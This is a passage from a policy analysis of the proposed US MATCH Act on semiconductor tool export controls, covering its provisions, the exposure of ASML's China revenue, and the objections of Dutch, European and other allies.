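It is harder to show that the H200 sales changed any ally's policy. The Netherlands was already criticising American restrictions in 2023, more than two years before Trump approved the sales, and still adopted its own controls that year. The sales probably gave Dutch ministers a better argument for resisting further American demands.

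### The Match Act

The proposed Match Act would bring allied tool controls up to the American standard, by agreement if possible and by American law if not. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced in April by two Republicans and two Democrats, sets out the steps:

1. Within 60 days of enactment, the Commerce and State departments list the tools that China cannot adequately make for itself and the Chinese facilities that should not receive them.
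2. The departments meanwhile ask supplier countries to control those tools and their servicing, and may offer "positive incentives".
3. By day 150, they certify for each country either that its rules have the same practical effect as the American ones, or that diplomacy has failed and more delay would materially harm US security.
4. If diplomacy has failed, Commerce must extend American controls to that country's tools.

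Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was taking concrete steps to align. If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, the deadline would be 19 May 2027, or 17 August with the full extension.

The bill would cover any foreign tool with American content, however little. It would also cover tools that contain a chip presumed to have been made with American technology, which could include almost any modern machine. The countrywide ban would not apply to fabs that foreign companies already run in China.

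The Senate text includes a test of outside supply, much like the Cold War rule on foreign availability. A tool is normally exempt if China and the other targeted countries can make enough to meet 75% of their own demand, and if a chipmaker elsewhere would be equally willing to use it. But officials must apply the test as of the date of enactment, so later growth in Chinese supply would not exempt a tool. The bill also covers all immersion DUV machines, regardless of the test.

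The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the version that a House committee considered in April, gives allies 240 days to align, with a possible 60 more. Commerce would have to act unless officials certified that every ally had done so. The act would expire after five years, but obligations already incurred would remain in force. The committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8.

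Both versions let Commerce lift the American controls on an ally that later adopts equivalent ones. If Commerce then finds that the ally has materially weakened its rules, it must reimpose the controls within 60 days. The chance to have the controls lifted gives an ally a reason to write its own rules, but Washington judges whether those rules are good enough.

### The case for the bill and its progress

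The sponsors argue that China still cannot make the most important tools, so a complete allied ban would stop it from making advanced chips. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said China probably could not make those chips without the tools "for years to come" (the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026)). The bill would also cover named Chinese companies and their affiliates. Lawmakers say this would stop a company from ordering a machine for an old fab and moving it to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

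American toolmakers also have a commercial interest in the bill, because they lose servicing work that their Dutch and Japanese rivals are still allowed to do. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, promises "a level playing field" in Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America’s chip making leadership*. But Applied Materials would lose sales, since the bill covers American tools too.

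Moolenaar told a Dutch newspaper that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push ASML out of the market. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, also expects China to build competing machines, but says losing access to ASML's would make it develop them faster. By the broker Bernstein's estimate, Chinese toolmakers had less than 10% of their home market in 2021 and have more than 25% in 2026. Over those years controls covered some foreign tools but left out many others.

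The bill stalled for months, then gained support in late 2026 after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive renewed concern about diverted chips. Its sponsors sought to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence law that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament that his main priority was to separate the bill from the defence act, according to *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

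He had not succeeded by 4 December 2026. Eastland reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, that the last committee chairman whose approval the bill needed had agreed to include it in the final defence package, which Congress still had to pass. Negotiators had softened the rule on servicing, so companies would need American permission to service restricted tools but would not be banned outright.

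That change could matter most. Chinese fabs already own enough machines to expand for several years, but without ASML's maintenance their yields would fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+. If Washington grants most servicing licences, the bill will do much less to limit Chinese output over the next few years.

### ASML's exposure

Chinese customers provided 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025, or about 9.5 billion of 32.7 billion euros. The company expects about 20% in 2026, which would be about 6.5 billion euros if total sales stayed the same. Some articles give China's share for 2025 as a third, which may refer to machine sales alone.

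Dassen has warned that a full ban on servicing machines in China could cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15% and its operating income by 16 to 17%. On 2025 sales, the lost revenue would be 4.6 to 4.9 billion euros. Servicing alone can't explain that much, because ASML earned 8.2 billion euros from services and upgrades worldwide, and the usual estimate of its Chinese service revenue is 1 to 1.5 billion dollars. Dassen's figure probably includes lost sales of new machines, which Chinese customers would not buy without a promise of maintenance.

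ASML could also face conflicting laws. Under decrees that China adopted in 2026, a foreign company can face severe punishment if it abandons a contract because another country's sanctions require it to. If an ASML office in China followed American orders to stop repairing a machine, it might break Chinese law.

### How the allies have responded

The Dutch government has objected most strongly. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and plans to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Sjoerdsma told parliament that it goes "way too far" (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). If Congress passes the bill, he intends to ask the administration not to enforce it. The Netherlands says it prefers to decide licences case by case.

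Germany has objected too, but its government's reasons are less well documented. German companies make important parts for ASML, including the optics, and the House bill would require officials to consider whether optics and lasers should count as chokepoints. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, also points to a disagreement over security. It argues that Russia is Europe's main threat and that European governments doubt whether the United States agrees.

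The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on 30 November that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. He also said that European controls had "no leakage". That may be true of goods that need a licence, but the American complaint is mostly about machines and repairs that European law allows.

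French ministers have promised support for the Netherlands. The trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said "all European Union instruments remain available", which could include the Blocking Statute. This 1996 EU law forbids European companies from obeying the foreign laws listed in its annex and lets them sue for losses those laws cause. The European Commission would first have to add the Match Act to the annex.

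The EU's blocking statute might do little to protect ASML. The EU used it in 2018 against renewed American sanctions on Iran, but large European companies left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in the United States. ASML also depends on the United States for parts, including light sources that its own subsidiary makes in San Diego. If the EU listed the Match Act under the statute, ASML would have to break either the American law or the European one.

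Japan has been much quieter, although Tokyo Electron earns a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does. Its relations with China have worsened since November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. China has since restricted dual-use exports to Japan. In September 2026, China began requiring importers of a Japanese chipmaking chemical to pay deposits of up to 99.2%, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Assess Impact from China's Antidumping Measures*.

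### Explaining the members' conduct

Fear of losing sales to outsiders explains little of the Dutch position so far. No Chinese company has a proven equivalent of ASML's immersion machines in volume production, and the only other makers are in Japan, which would face the same deadline. ASML does fear a future Chinese competitor, but the Netherlands would have the same worry under controls it set itself.

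Lost revenue explains more of the Dutch government's behavior. It accepted a ban on EUV machines before ASML had delivered any to China, but still allows the servicing of hundreds of DUV machines there, which brings in money every year. However, Dutch opposition has grown as China's share of ASML's sales has fallen, the opposite of what revenue alone would predict. The government has also adopted costly controls several times when it could write them itself. Dutch ministers therefore seem to mean what they say about sovereignty, even though the argument is also a convenient way to defend a large company.

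Japan is the best evidence that a member's view of the threat matters. Relative to the size of its toolmakers, it has at least as much revenue at stake as the Netherlands, and Washington would override its law in the same way. But Japan faces China directly, relies on American forces for its defence, and has not objected publicly. Japanese officials may be objecting in private or letting the Dutch take the blame, so this silence doesn't prove that Japan consents.

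US policy on chip controls depends on who is deciding, so allies cannot assume it will last. Trump has treated the controls as something to trade. In 2025 he suspended for a year a rule that extended them to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies, and his policy on Nvidia's H200 chips earned the government a share of the sales revenue. Most of the lawmakers behind the Match Act see China mainly as a military rival and want to take away his discretion over the controls. In 2025 the White House backed an Nvidia-led campaign that got an earlier chip bill removed from the defence law.

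### Coercion and membership

Earlier American pressure led the Netherlands to restrict more exports. In 2019 American officials showed the Dutch prime minister an intelligence assessment, and the licence for ASML's first EUV delivery to China lapsed. Washington also claimed authority over two older DUV machines, but handed their licensing to the Dutch once they had updated their controls. Both disputes concerned only one or two models, whereas Reagan's broader attempt to impose American law on European pipeline companies provoked open resistance.

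A threat is also less likely to work if an ally doubts that Washington will carry it out. Suppose aligning with the American rules would cost the Netherlands 6.5 billion euros a year in sales, while refusing would cost 8.5 billion if the United States enforced the law and nothing if it did not. Security benefits aside, the Dutch would lose less on average by refusing unless they thought enforcement was more than 76% likely. The Match Act makes enforcement more likely by making the regulations compulsory, but the Senate version still relies on officials to certify that diplomacy has failed. Sjoerdsma has also described enforcement as a choice the administration can make, according to tv3.lt's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*.

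The Netherlands is unlikely to respond by dropping its controls, because that would anger Washington and American law would still cover many of the same machines. Dutch officials could instead share less information, investigate suspicious orders less thoroughly or decline to control the next type of tool. Coercion may keep a member's rules in place but make that member less useful to the club. It would also give ASML and its suppliers a reason to replace American parts, though the bill's treatment of chips would make it hard to escape American authority.

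The allies have no similar way to make the United States keep to its own export limits. Congress may partly do so through the AI Overwatch Act, another bill in the defence package, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The H200 is a generation older, so the president could apparently still approve its sale while asking the Dutch to withhold the tools Chinese firms use to make competing chips.
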